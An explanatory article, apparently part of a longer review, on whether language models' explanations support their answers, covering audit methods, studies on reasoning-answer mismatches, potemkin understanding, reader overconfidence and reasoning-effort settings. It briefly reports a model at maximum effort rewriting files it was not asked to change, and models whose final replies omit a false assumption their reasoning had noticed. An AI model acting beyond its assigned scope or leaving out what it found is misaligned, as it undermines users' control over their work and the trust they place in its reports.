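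Ikram and colleagues collected 26,584 such explanations and had another model rate how much each resembled a real student's mistake. That model gave 23.8% of them the lowest score, which the researchers reserved mainly for correct-then-fudge and for explanations with broken arithmetic or logic. They don't report the two separately. The wrong answers also came from a dataset, and the prompt told Claude to play a confident student who never backtracks, so the figure doesn't measure how often a model fudges an explanation of its own wrong answer.

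The other explanations may be a bigger problem for readers. The judge gave 67.3% of them the highest score, for presenting a believable mistake that led to the wrong answer. An explanation can therefore be coherent and support its answer because the model wrote it to reach that answer.

Models also give explanations that openly contradict their answers. GPT-4 gave the wrong order for the Bruce story, then retold the events correctly. In other cases, the explanation is the part that is wrong. After training on explanations, LLaVA correctly answered that the orange airport vehicles in a photograph were for air traffic, but then explained that they were shuttles for carrying passengers.

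## Audits that grade the explanation as well as the answer

Someone had to read GPT-4's explanation to find that it retold the Bruce story correctly despite giving a wrong answer, because an accuracy score covers only the answer. In an audit, people or another model grade both the explanation and the answer for hundreds or thousands of replies. Either can be right or wrong, as in the apple problem, so there are four cases. The table shows what needs fixing in each, using the equation 3(*x* − 2) = 24, where *x* is 10.

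| Explanation | Final answer | Right explanation? | Right answer? | What needs fixing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 ÷ 3 = 8, so *x* − 2 = 8 and *x* = 10 | 10 | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| 24 ÷ 3 = 8, so *x* − 2 = 8 and *x* = 10 | 8 | Yes | No | The final number |
| 24 ÷ 3 = 12, so *x* − 2 = 12 and *x* = 12 − 2 = 10 | 10 | No | Yes | The reasoning |
| 24 ÷ 3 = 8, so *x* − 2 = 8 and *x* = 8 − 2 = 6 | 6 | No | No | The reasoning |

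The two replies of 10 are both scored as correct, although one reached 10 through two errors that cancel. The replies of 8 and 6 are both scored as wrong, although the model that answered 8 had solved the equation.

Checking the explanation as well as the answer matters to anyone trying to fix a model's errors. In a case from *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a model wrote that dividing 1,024 by 33 leaves a remainder of 29, when it leaves 1. It used the wrong remainder in later steps, which led to a wrong answer. Correcting only the final number would leave the division error in place.

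### How often reasoning fails to support the answer

Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, a study from Meta, tested whether models' reasoning supports the answers they give. The questions were multiple choice, on factual subjects such as history and government, in six languages. The researchers tested four Llama and Qwen models without built-in reasoning, plus Qwen3-32B with it on and off, and told all of them to think step by step. They then took about 65,000 replies and:

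1. Translated the non-English ones into English.
2. Removed the final answer from each.
3. Had a judge model, Llama 4 Scout, read the question and the remaining reasoning and pick the option that the reasoning supported, or mark it inconclusive.
4. Counted a mismatch when the judge's choice differed from the model's answer.

The table gives the lowest and highest mismatch rates among the six sets of results.

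| Language | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.9–3.1% | 0.6–2.0% | 3.4–12.9% |
| Spanish | 1.7–4.2% | 0.7–2.4% | 8.1–17.1% |
| Ukrainian | 2.3–4.9% | 0.7–1.9% | 9.0–20.6% |
| Arabic | 3.2–6.1% | 0.9–2.1% | 13.3–21.8% |
| Hindi | 3.2–8.0% | 1.0–2.7% | 11.6–27.0% |
| Korean | 8.5–13.3% | 6.3–8.9% | 18.0–28.1% |

In English, mismatches were about six to nine times as common when the answer was wrong. But wrong answers usually came with reasoning that supported them. For every 1,000 English questions, Llama 4 Scout's own results work out to roughly:

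| | Reasoning supports the answer | Reasoning doesn't support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 859 | 12 |
| Wrong answer | 115 | 14 |

The reasoning matched the answer in 115 of the 129 wrong replies, so checking for mismatches would miss most of the errors.

The other 14 replies may not contain the right solution either. If a model wrongly answers B, reasoning that doesn't support B might support the right option, a different wrong option or no single option. In one Korean reply, the model had to estimate what share of the world's population lived in poorer countries. It ended its reasoning by suggesting 40% or 55% and saying it needed more data, so the judge marked the reasoning inconclusive. Ovalle and colleagues don't report how many mismatches were of each kind.

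#### How far to trust the judge

Two people also read a small sample of the reasoning. On the 24 replies where they agreed with each other, the judge agreed with them on only 15 (62.5%). With so few replies, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 79%.

If the judge made this many mistakes on ordinary replies, it should have reported far more mismatches than 1% to 3% in English. The sample may have been unusually hard, or the judge's mistakes may have tended to match the model's answer. The judge could see the question, so it might sometimes have picked the correct option instead of the one the reasoning supported. This would hide mismatches when the model's answer was right and create false ones when it was wrong, exaggerating the difference in mismatch rates between right and wrong answers.

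In one printed example, the judge makes a clear grading error. The reasoning supports option D, that population growth has been greatest in Africa, which is the poorest region but has steady economic growth. The judge's notes describe this argument but assign it to option A, which says that Africa has the lowest economic growth, so the judge's explanation doesn't match its own answer.

Newer models may be better judges of reasoning. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found that models are worse at evaluating mathematical reasoning than at producing it, but that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 did better than the other models tested.

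#### Differences between languages

Ovalle and colleagues link the higher mismatch rates to non-Latin scripts, but their results fit this explanation poorly. Ukrainian uses the Cyrillic alphabet, but its rates are close to those for Spanish. Even when the answers are right, Korean has mismatch rates of at least 6.3%, while no other language exceeds 2.7%.

Translation errors could explain some of this. The researchers checked translation quality on only 30 replies, all originally in Spanish, and found errors in two. A problem specific to translating Korean could have raised the rate for every model.

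### Grading reasoning in different question formats

Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways…*, had people grade the models' reasoning. They posed 300 GSM8K problems and 300 puzzles about people moving objects between rooms, each as a short-answer, a multiple-choice and a true-or-false question. The last multiple-choice option was always "Something else". Graders counted reasoning as right only if every step was correct.

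The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems with correct reasoning and the percentage with the correct option selected. In the multiple-choice version shown, "Something else" was always the correct option.

| Model | "Something else": reasoning | "Something else": selection | True: reasoning | True: selection | False: reasoning | False: selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
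| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 97.7 | 95.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 97.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.0 | 16.7 | 78.0 | 75.7 | 79.3 | 96.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.7 | 19.0 | 76.7 | 73.7 | 77.3 | 86.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 54.0 | 2.0 | 57.0 | 98.3 | 45.7 | 10.0 |

GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80.0% of the problems whose answer was "Something else" but chose that option on only 16.7%. So it reasoned correctly and then selected the wrong option on at least 63.3% of them, or 190 problems. The models often picked the number closest to their own result instead. Changing the option's wording to "None of the above" raised GPT-3.5's score to only 32.3%.

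Gemma had the opposite problem on true-or-false questions. It scored 98.3% when the right answer was "True" and 10.0% when the right answer was "False", so it evidently answered "True" almost regardless of the question. On at least 41.3% of the problems where "True" was right, it got the answer right with wrong reasoning.

Song and colleagues also sorted the faulty replies, those with wrong reasoning, a wrong selection or both. The table shows the patterns in which only the reasoning or only the selection was wrong. The multiple-choice figures come from tests where any option could be right.

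| Reasoning | Selection | Pattern | How common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Guessing correctly, sometimes before reasoning | About 96% of Gemma's faulty true-or-false replies |
| Wrong | Right | Getting close enough to pick the right option | About 1% of Gemma's faulty multiple-choice replies |
| Wrong | Right | Correctly choosing "Something else" after a mistake | About 11% of GPT-4o's faulty multiple-choice replies |
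| Right | Wrong | Picking the wrong option after a valid calculation | About 9% of Llama's faulty multiple-choice replies |
| Right | Wrong | Failing to choose "Something else" when no option fits | About 29% of Gemma's and 14% of Llama's faulty multiple-choice replies |
| Right | Wrong | Not selecting anything | Mainly GPT-4o |

Each grader read different replies, so the study doesn't measure how often two graders would agree. The large differences in the first table are unlikely to depend on borderline judgments, but the smaller percentages might. The models were also old or small, and GPT-4o, the strongest, had a much smaller gap between reasoning and selection on GSM8K.

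### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Requiring every step to be correct is a strict standard, especially for models that reason at length, because they can make a mistake and then abandon it. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had several models look for defects in the reasoning of Nemotron 3 Super, which solved 80% of a set of 2026 math competition problems.

| | Defects per solution | Fatal defects per solution |
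| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Wrong answer | 4.86 | 2.31 |

Solutions with a right answer contained an average of about one defect and 0.17 fatal defects, so at most 17% of them can have contained a fatal defect. A strict grader might therefore reject many explanations whose main argument is sound. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) similarly found that models don't use most of their wrong steps to reach the final answer.

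Answer options also let a model recover from a flawed argument. In chemistry questions, for example, a model can write down a molecule's structure incorrectly and still pick the right option. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) hid the options on 2,576 medical questions, and the average accuracy of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of these questions may have several reasonable answers without the options, so losing the chance to recognize or guess the right choice may not explain the whole drop. Still, choosing the right option is weak evidence that a model could have produced the answer by itself.

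Sometimes there is almost no reasoning to grade. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested models on counting, including on inputs longer than they could handle reliably. The models gave 80 right answers on these long inputs, 30 of them without actually counting.

### Why a right explanation comes with a wrong answer

A model that answers first may solve the problem correctly only when it explains its answer. Song and colleagues tested this most clearly by adding "Solve the question first" to the true-or-false questions, because models tended to choose before solving. On the problems where "False" was right, the instruction raised Gemma's selection accuracy from 10.0% to 65.0%, but its reasoning accuracy rose only from 45.7% to 57.0%. Most of the gain in selection accuracy must therefore have come from Gemma's answers matching its reasoning more often.

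The instruction also lowered Gemma's score from 98.3% to 77.7% when "True" was right, because Gemma no longer chose "True" almost every time. Averaged over both versions, its accuracy rose from 54.2% to 71.3%. Llama 3 8B did worse in both versions when told to solve first.

GPT-3.5 also became less sensitive to wording when it was told to solve the problem first. Without that instruction, replacing "True or False" with "Yes or No" cut its accuracy from 75.7% to 49.0% on problems where the proposed answer was correct. With the instruction, it scored about 80% with either wording.

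Even a model that reasons first can copy the wrong result into its answer. When solving 3(*x* − 2) = 24, it might find that *x* − 2 = 8 and return 8 instead of 10, as in an invented example in *TrAC* (2026). *TrAC* has the model state its answer again after the reasoning and compares the two answers. Song and colleagues' 9% figure for Llama is the closest measurement of such errors, but it also includes errors in converting units or decimals, so the rate for copying errors alone is unknown.

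Another cause is a contradiction that the model never resolves. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) distinguishes several kinds, including reversal, where the reasoning clearly reaches one conclusion and the answer gives another, and abandonment, where the answer ignores something important in the reasoning. In an example from *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a model had to decide which of three statements were enough to identify a number. It correctly showed that the first statement combined with either of the others gives 43, but then chose an answer that contradicted this. It had also made a mistake about the other two statements, so its explanation was only partly right.

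Abandonment can be common when a question contains a false assumption. *RPCBench* (2026) tested this with requests for recommendations. In 21% of replies from seven models with built-in reasoning (6,625 of 31,172), the reasoning identified the false assumption but the final answer didn't mention it.

The grader can also cause the mismatch, as when Ovalle and colleagues' judge recorded A for an argument that supported D. In *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models*, D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues (2026) planned to have GPT-4o grade the replies of six medical models, but its grading was inconsistent, so three people graded them instead. Model judges can be much more reliable when they only have to compare a reply with a known answer. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, a medical expert agreed with 49 of 50 such verdicts by Claude Sonnet 5.

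None of these causes applies when the explanation was never right. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* reports that in 434 of 697 wrong replies, the reasoning didn't lead to the number given. Some of these replies stopped early or contradicted themselves. Others described the task without doing any arithmetic, or gave a number before any counting and then justified it. Classifying all 434 as right explanations with wrong answers would badly overestimate how often the models had solved the problem.

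### Explaining a concept and then misapplying it

A model can also explain an idea correctly in one reply and misuse it in another. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly described an ABAB rhyme scheme, where alternate lines rhyme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said so.

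Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly looked real from the outside. It isn't an explanation-answer mismatch, because the model gives the explanation and the wrong answer in response to different questions.

Mancoridis and colleagues first explain why exams work for people. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and their mistakes are usually consistent. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions, which the researchers call a keystone, can therefore show whether a person understands a concept.

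Let *f*(*s*) be 1 if someone treats the text *s* as a valid use of a concept and 0 otherwise, and let *g* be the correct interpretation. A set *S* is a keystone if, for every interpretation *f* that a person might have:

*f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) for every *s* in *S* implies that *f* = *g*

A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it answers every question on a test of that concept correctly but still misunderstands it. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, passing a human exam doesn't show that they understand the subject.

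To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were right. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

| Task | Published rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
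| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The published rate for the first task is twice the error rate, so that guessing between two options gives a rate of 100%. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, criticizes this scaling for making the numbers look bigger. The post halves all three rates, to about 28%, 20% and 20%, but the paper says the researchers scaled only the classification results, so the other two rates should stay at 40%.

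The post's stronger objection is that people can also memorize a definition without being able to use it. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show how much worse the models were than people who gave equally good definitions. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the mistakes in their examples, but a few striking examples don't show how often people make such mistakes. They also found that requiring models to classify several examples correctly, as well as define the concept, made later answers only slightly more reliable. The study is good evidence that a correct definition from these models didn't guarantee correct use, and weaker evidence that their misunderstandings were unlike those of people.

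The researchers also asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether the text was an example. With the same scaling undone, GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and o3-mini only 1.5%. Greater consistency didn't always mean better use of a concept. DeepSeek-R1, which has built-in reasoning, contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3 but made more errors when editing examples (52% compared with 36%).

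The same problem can affect questions about other people's beliefs. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) found that models sometimes answered the supporting questions correctly but got the question that depended on them wrong. It recommends scoring recognition and application separately.

#### Stating a rule without testing it

In *Guessing Without Momentum*, Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) studied a newer model, a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, playing ARC-AGI-3 games. Players have to discover the rules and goals of these games themselves.

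In one game, the player must make a key match a goal in shape, color and orientation. In all four recorded plays, the model identified the new color-changing tile at the start of the third level. In three of them, it went to the goal first, with the key still the wrong color, and lost a life. In all seven human recordings, the player used the color tile before the one that turns the key.

Telling the model to check its work didn't solve the problem. The researchers took points in several games where the model had misread evidence and compared its next step with the one taken in a successful play. At one of these points, the steps matched in 15 of 32 replies to the original request, 3 of 16 replies when the model was given advice to check, and 15 of 16 when it was given a note stating the fact it had missed. Training the model to check its rules more often also led it to complete fewer levels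 in new games under the same time limits.

But a single failure doesn't show that a model can't apply a rule. Aioanei and colleagues restored four failed plays to an earlier point and let the model continue ten times from each without help. It completed the level in 19 of the 40 attempts. Mancoridis and colleagues graded only one written example for each pair of model and concept, 224 in total, so some of the failures they found might also have disappeared on a second attempt.

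### How experts rate explanations

*TT-XAI* (2025) compared explanations that Llama 3 70B wrote from two prompts. One prompt contained the full text of a clinical case, and the other also listed the case's important keywords. Three medical specialists rated the explanations out of 5.

| Prompt | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Specialist 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full text | 2.73 | 1.55 | 3.45 | 2.58 |
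| Full text and keywords | 3.11 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 3.15 |

Most of the improvement comes from one specialist's scores, and without them the average gain falls from 0.57 to 0.13. The keywords may help, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on who is reading. The comparison also doesn't show whether specialists prefer explanations written before or after the answer.

A high rating for an explanation doesn't necessarily mean that the model could have answered the question. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, gave GPT-4 and PaLM 2 the right answers to medical exam questions and asked them to explain why each was best. People with graduate degrees in medicine or healthcare rated the explanations for 30 questions.

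| Model | Accuracy when answering by itself | Correctness of explanations | Completeness | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 60.7% | 4.45 | 3.35 | 4.61 |
| PaLM 2 | 42.9% | 4.35 | 2.67 | 4.53 |

GPT-4 was almost 18 points more accurate when it had to answer the questions itself, but its explanations scored only slightly higher for correctness when the right answer was supplied. The difference was larger for completeness, which measured whether the explanation justified accepting or rejecting each option.

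Automatic scores were a poor substitute for these ratings. Chen and colleagues tested eleven of them on GPT-4's explanations, including measures of word overlap with an expert's explanation and scores from another language model. The scores' correlations with the human correctness ratings ranged from −0.06 to 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. All eleven correlated negatively with completeness.

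With only 30 explanations, a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.36 to differ clearly from zero, and only one was, at −0.37 with completeness. A moderate relationship is still possible for some scores, but the study gives no good reason to rely on them. One automatic score ranked MedAlpaca's output first for consistency, although that model had mostly copied pieces of the question instead of explaining anything.

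Experts can also disagree with the answer key. For questions on children's hormone disorders, D'Amario and colleagues had a specialist review the explanations for answers that did not match the key. Some contained clinical oversights, but others were clinically acceptable. An answer marked wrong on a medical test may therefore be defensible.

In the same study, the best model scored 35% with each of two nearly identical prompts but gave the same answer to only 64% of the questions. The small change in wording affected more than a third of the answers, which someone comparing only the scores would have missed.

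### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, and asked how likely the model's answer was to be right. Participants tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

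For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers recorded the model's answer before asking it to explain that answer. The explanation therefore couldn't have improved the answer, as chain-of-thought reasoning might. This makes the experiment a good test of replies that answer first and explain afterward, where a reader can easily mistake a detailed justification for evidence of careful reasoning.

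Participants may have been more overconfident in the models' answers than people are in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were uncertain, and the three models got only 50% to 63% right. A reader used to more accurate answers could reasonably have expected better. The participants also mostly lacked expertise in the subjects, so the effect might be smaller among specialists.

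Retrieved evidence, like explanations, can leave readers too confident. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged claims with a model's explanation, retrieved evidence or both. Their average confidence stayed above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when their judgments were wrong. They were less confident with explanations alone than with retrieved evidence, whether or not they were right.

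Changing the wording of an explanation can reduce the problem. Steyvers and colleagues had models express low, medium or high confidence at the start of their explanations. When this wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, readers' confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

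## Frontier models that reason by default

The strongest models of late 2026 mostly reason before they reply, even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. Telling them to think step by step therefore adds to reasoning they already do, and telling them to answer directly may remove only the part that users see.

### Which models let developers turn reasoning off

Only some of OpenAI's models accept a reasoning effort of "none", which turns built-in reasoning off.

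| Model | Does it accept "none"? |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning models before GPT-5.1 | No |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes, and "none" is the default |
| GPT-5.6 | Yes, but the default is "medium" |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No, the lowest level is "low" |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | No |

The first two rows come from Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, the GPT-5.6 row from OpenAI, the GPT-6 rows from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, and the last row from TrustList's product listing, *GPT-6.2 Astra*. In the GPT-6 family, the cheaper models tend to let users turn reasoning off, while the most capable ones don't. A paper that reports only a model's name can leave it unclear whether the model used built-in reasoning. GPT-5.1, for example, does none unless someone changes the setting.

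Anthropic doesn't let developers switch off reasoning in Claude Fable 5.1 either. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's guide to the newer model, recommends adjusting the effort level when easy requests take too long. According to *LLM Reasoning Modes (5/6)* (2026), a post on maju-tech's personal blog, Claude's effort setting affects thinking, visible text and tool use, while OpenAI has a separate setting for the length of the reply. Changing the effort level on Claude may therefore change the explanation as well as the hidden reasoning.

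### A short reply can follow long reasoning

OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, includes an example in which someone asks for the capital of France and the model replies with one sentence naming Paris. A summary of the hidden reasoning shows that the model first considered mentioning the city's history and art, then decided to keep the reply short. Someone who saw only the reply would think the model had answered without reasoning first.

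In another sample from the guide, 1,024 of the response's 1,186 output tokens are hidden reasoning, and the other 162 are the visible reply.

If the model has already written hidden reasoning *r*, the gain from also writing visible reasoning *c* is:

accuracy with *r* and *c* − accuracy with *r*

This gain can be close to zero even if the model depends heavily on reasoning, just as it can when a model is asked for a direct answer but includes reasoning anyway. That is probably why "think step by step" made so little difference to the reasoning models that Meincke and colleagues tested.

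The formula assumes that the instruction doesn't change *r*, which isn't always true. Asking for only the answer made one of the small Qwen3 models in Sin and colleagues' study skip its hidden reasoning on most of a set of competition problems. A low score under "answer directly" could therefore come from losing hidden reasoning, visible reasoning or both.

Limiting the length of the reply doesn't reliably produce a direct answer either. Hidden reasoning counts towards the limit on output tokens, so a model can reach the limit before it writes anything visible. OpenAI recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start experimenting. Such a model might return no visible text under the 16-token limit that Ariel and colleagues used for forced answers.

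GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 can also reason between parts of a visible reply. If a model states its answer, reasons again and then explains, its explanation may draw on reasoning that came too late to affect the answer.

### What developers advise

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for models such as o3 and o4-mini, advises against chain-of-thought prompts. It says that telling these models to "think step by step" or "explain your reasoning" is unnecessary, and that "think step by step" can sometimes hinder them, but it gives no figures for either claim. But it also recommends describing a successful result precisely and encouraging the model to keep reasoning until it achieves that result.

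OpenAI later also advised against giving GPT-5.5 step-by-step plans for a task unless the exact path matters, and recommended describing the desired outcome instead. *OpenAI Publishes Model Guide for GPT-6 Family* (2026) quotes Eric Provencher, who works on developer experience at OpenAI, as saying that "overly specific guidance can now hinder results where it previously helped".

The advice for Claude is similar. *【Day 15】Adaptive Thinking 是什麼？* (Chill 77, 2026), a tutorial in Chinese, explains that newer Claude models decide whether to think and how deeply, so developers rarely need to ask them to think.

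If OpenAI is right about detailed guidance, a plan like the one that helped GPT-4 with the Bruce story could now hurt performance. But recommendations like these don't show how large the effect is or on which tasks it occurs.

### The same logic problems across three generations

In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) tested leading models from December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025 on 300 true-or-false questions. The questions came from PrOntoQA, which generates logic problems, and needed one, two or three steps of deduction. The researchers chose a hard version with irrelevant statements and rules that contradict reality. For example, a problem might include the rule that every cat is a reptile.

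The "bottom up" prompt was longer and taught the model to start from the stated facts and apply rules until it reached the conclusion. The last two columns give the average number of tokens the model wrote.

| Model | No instruction | Step by step | Bottom up | Tokens, no instruction | Tokens, step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (2023) | 47.0% | 65.0% | 69.0% | 20 | 462 |
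| GPT-4 (2023) | 83.0% | 75.0% | 95.0% | 2 | 123 |
| Gemini (2023) | 48.0% | 40.7% | 72.0% | 3 | 288 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 93.3% | 93.0% | 95.3% | 300 | 430 |
| Claude (2024) | 83.0% | 83.7% | 97.3% | 316 | 411 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 73.3% | 86.3% | 98.3% | 88 | 271 |
| o3 (2025) | 96.7% | 90.7% | 100% | 891 | 1,055 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 98.7% | 98.7% | 100% | 214 | 700 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 94.3% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 1,812 | 1,990 |

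McGinness and Baumgartner call the Claude model 3.5 Sonnet in one place and Opus in others.

The instruction to think step by step lengthened the older models' replies far more than the newer ones'. GPT-4 usually wrote only "True" or "False" without the instruction, and about 60 times as many tokens with it. GPT-4o already wrote 300 tokens without it, and the instruction increased that by less than half.

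It also changed the accuracy of all three 2023 models by 7 to 18 points, and two of them got worse. Of the six newer models, only Llama and o3 changed by more than 1.4 points.

GPT-4 lost 8 points, but the share of its correct answers with every necessary step written out rose from 1% to 91.7%, giving readers much more to check. The original Gemini scored 40.7%, slightly below the range of about 41% to 59% that McGinness and Baumgartner's method gives for random guessing. The model may sometimes have reasoned from real-world facts instead of the rules in the problem.

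o3's 6-point loss is probably too large to be chance, but it isn't strong evidence that the instruction harmed its reasoning. Some replies in the study were blank or unfinished because of software errors and token limits, and the researchers counted unclear answers as "False". When the step-by-step prompt also included a solved example, o3 got every question right.

#### Ceilings and strategies

The newest models gained so little partly because they had little room to improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro could have gained at most 1.3 points. Claude's 2024 result is more informative because it started at 83.0%, which left plenty of room. Claude was already writing out its reasoning, and "think step by step" added only 0.7 points.

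The bottom-up prompt, however, raised the same model's accuracy by 14.3 points, so a specific strategy can help even when a general request to reason doesn't. None of the 2025 models gained more than 3.3 points from the bottom-up prompt, but they already scored 94% or higher without it, so their results don't show whether such strategies still help on harder problems.

The newer models were better at laying out their reasoning in the requested order. When the prompt asked for "top down" reasoning, from the question back to the facts, GPT-4 got 98.7% of the answers right. Only 45.7% of those replies gave the necessary steps in that order, compared with 72% for GPT-4o and 96.7% for DeepSeek-R1. McGinness and Baumgartner call this measure "faithfulness", although it covers only the written steps.

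One study attributes most of the improvement between 2023 and 2024 to hidden prompts that made models reason. Training could explain it equally well, and the researchers could not see what hidden prompts the commercial models received.

### Restricting how a model reasons

In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the form of the reasoning matters. They used system instructions to make GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 reason only in code, only in comments (ordinary language without code), in both, freely, or not at all. The problems came from GSM8K and two much harder competitions, AIME and HMMT.

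With no token limit, accuracy ranged from 79% to 100% on GSM8K and from 3% to 83% on HMMT. When the instruction ruled out reasoning, three of the models solved only 3% to 10% of the HMMT problems, while Gemini solved 50%. In most cases, accuracy was at least as high with comments as with free reasoning. On GSM8K, for example, Gemini scored 100% with comments and 89% with free reasoning.

Su and colleagues then limited each model to between 10% and 70% of the tokens it had used in the same condition without a limit. These are some of the results on AIME:

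| Model | Tokens allowed | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30% | No reasoning 47%, free reasoning 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | No reasoning 53%, free reasoning 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | No reasoning 67%, free reasoning 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30% | Code 43%, comments 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | Code 47%, comments 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 10% | Code 77%, free reasoning 83% |
| Grok 4.1 | 30% | Code 90%, comments 90%, both 80% |

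Su and colleagues suggest that unfinished reasoning misleads a model. A simpler explanation is that many replies ran out of tokens before they reached an answer. When He and colleagues cut reasoning short and made the model answer, accuracy stayed close to the share of problems where the shortened reasoning already contained the answer. Forcing an answer at each cutoff in *Broken Chains* would help distinguish between the two explanations.

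The "no reasoning" scores are also suspiciously high. DeepSeek got about half the AIME problems right, even though the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and guessing almost never works. It may have reasoned despite the instruction not to. If it had normally written only the answer, halving its tokens would have left it almost no room to write anything. Su and colleagues chose models that can switch between reasoning and non-reasoning modes but don't report which mode they used in each condition.

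The comparison between code and comments has a different problem, because Su and colleagues ran the code to get its answers, so a computer did the arithmetic. They think code does better when the output is cut off because even part of a program carries meaning, but a partial program usually won't run. The programs that succeeded may instead have been short enough to finish before the cutoff.

Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The AIME percentages are consistent with a test of 30 problems, in which case Grok's drop from 90% to 80% would be a difference of only three problems. The study provides good evidence that models respond very differently to tight token limits, but weaker evidence about why they do.

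### More effort and better answers

Setting an effort level changes hidden reasoning more directly than adding a sentence to the prompt. In its guide, OpenAI suggests "none" for tasks such as voice conversations and classification, "medium" as a starting point for GPT-5.5, and "xhigh" only when a developer's own tests show a clear benefit. The guide doesn't include accuracy results for any level. For developers moving to GPT-5.6 from GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends testing their current level against the one below it.

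Experiments that used the same questions at several levels of reasoning effort support testing whether more effort helps before paying for it. On Tomlinson and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.2 was already nearly perfect at low effort, leaving almost no room for improvement at higher levels. On HiToM, o3 did worse at its highest effort than at its lowest, possibly because of a token limit.

Users report losses too. *I Maxed Out Fable 5 and Regretted It* (Jozefiak, 2026) describes Claude Fable 5 at maximum effort rewriting files it had not been asked to change and turning a two-line fix into a much larger one. This is one person's experience without a controlled comparison, but measuring accuracy on exam questions would not reveal this kind of failure.

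The best level may also change with each release. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, so a level that suited an older model could be higher than a newer one needs.

### Instructions to be brief

An old instruction can work badly when a model's default style changes. GPT-6 Astra tends to write detailed, heavily formatted replies, while GPT-6.2 Astra is more concise by default. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* that OpenAI therefore suggests developers reconsider instructions such as "be concise". An instruction that usefully trimmed the older model's replies could make the newer model's too short to follow.

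This advice is about how clear the replies are. Whether brevity costs accuracy probably depends on what gets shorter:

- **Visible reasoning in a model with built-in reasoning off:** the loss can be large, as when GPT-5.2 had to reason in 50 or 100 words.
- **Hidden reasoning:** accuracy could fall in the same way, but a reader wouldn't see the cause.
- **Only the final reply:** the main answer should stay the same, but the model may leave out a correction or warning. *RPCBench* already found many replies that failed to mention a false assumption the model had noticed while reasoning, and an instruction to be brief might make this more common.

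The last possibility matters most for factual errors. A test that scores only the main answer could show no harm from brevity even if readers were left believing something false. A fair test would compare short and ordinary replies to the same questions, including some with false assumptions, and check every factual claim as well as what each reply omits. Counting only errors per reply would favor short replies, since they make fewer claims.

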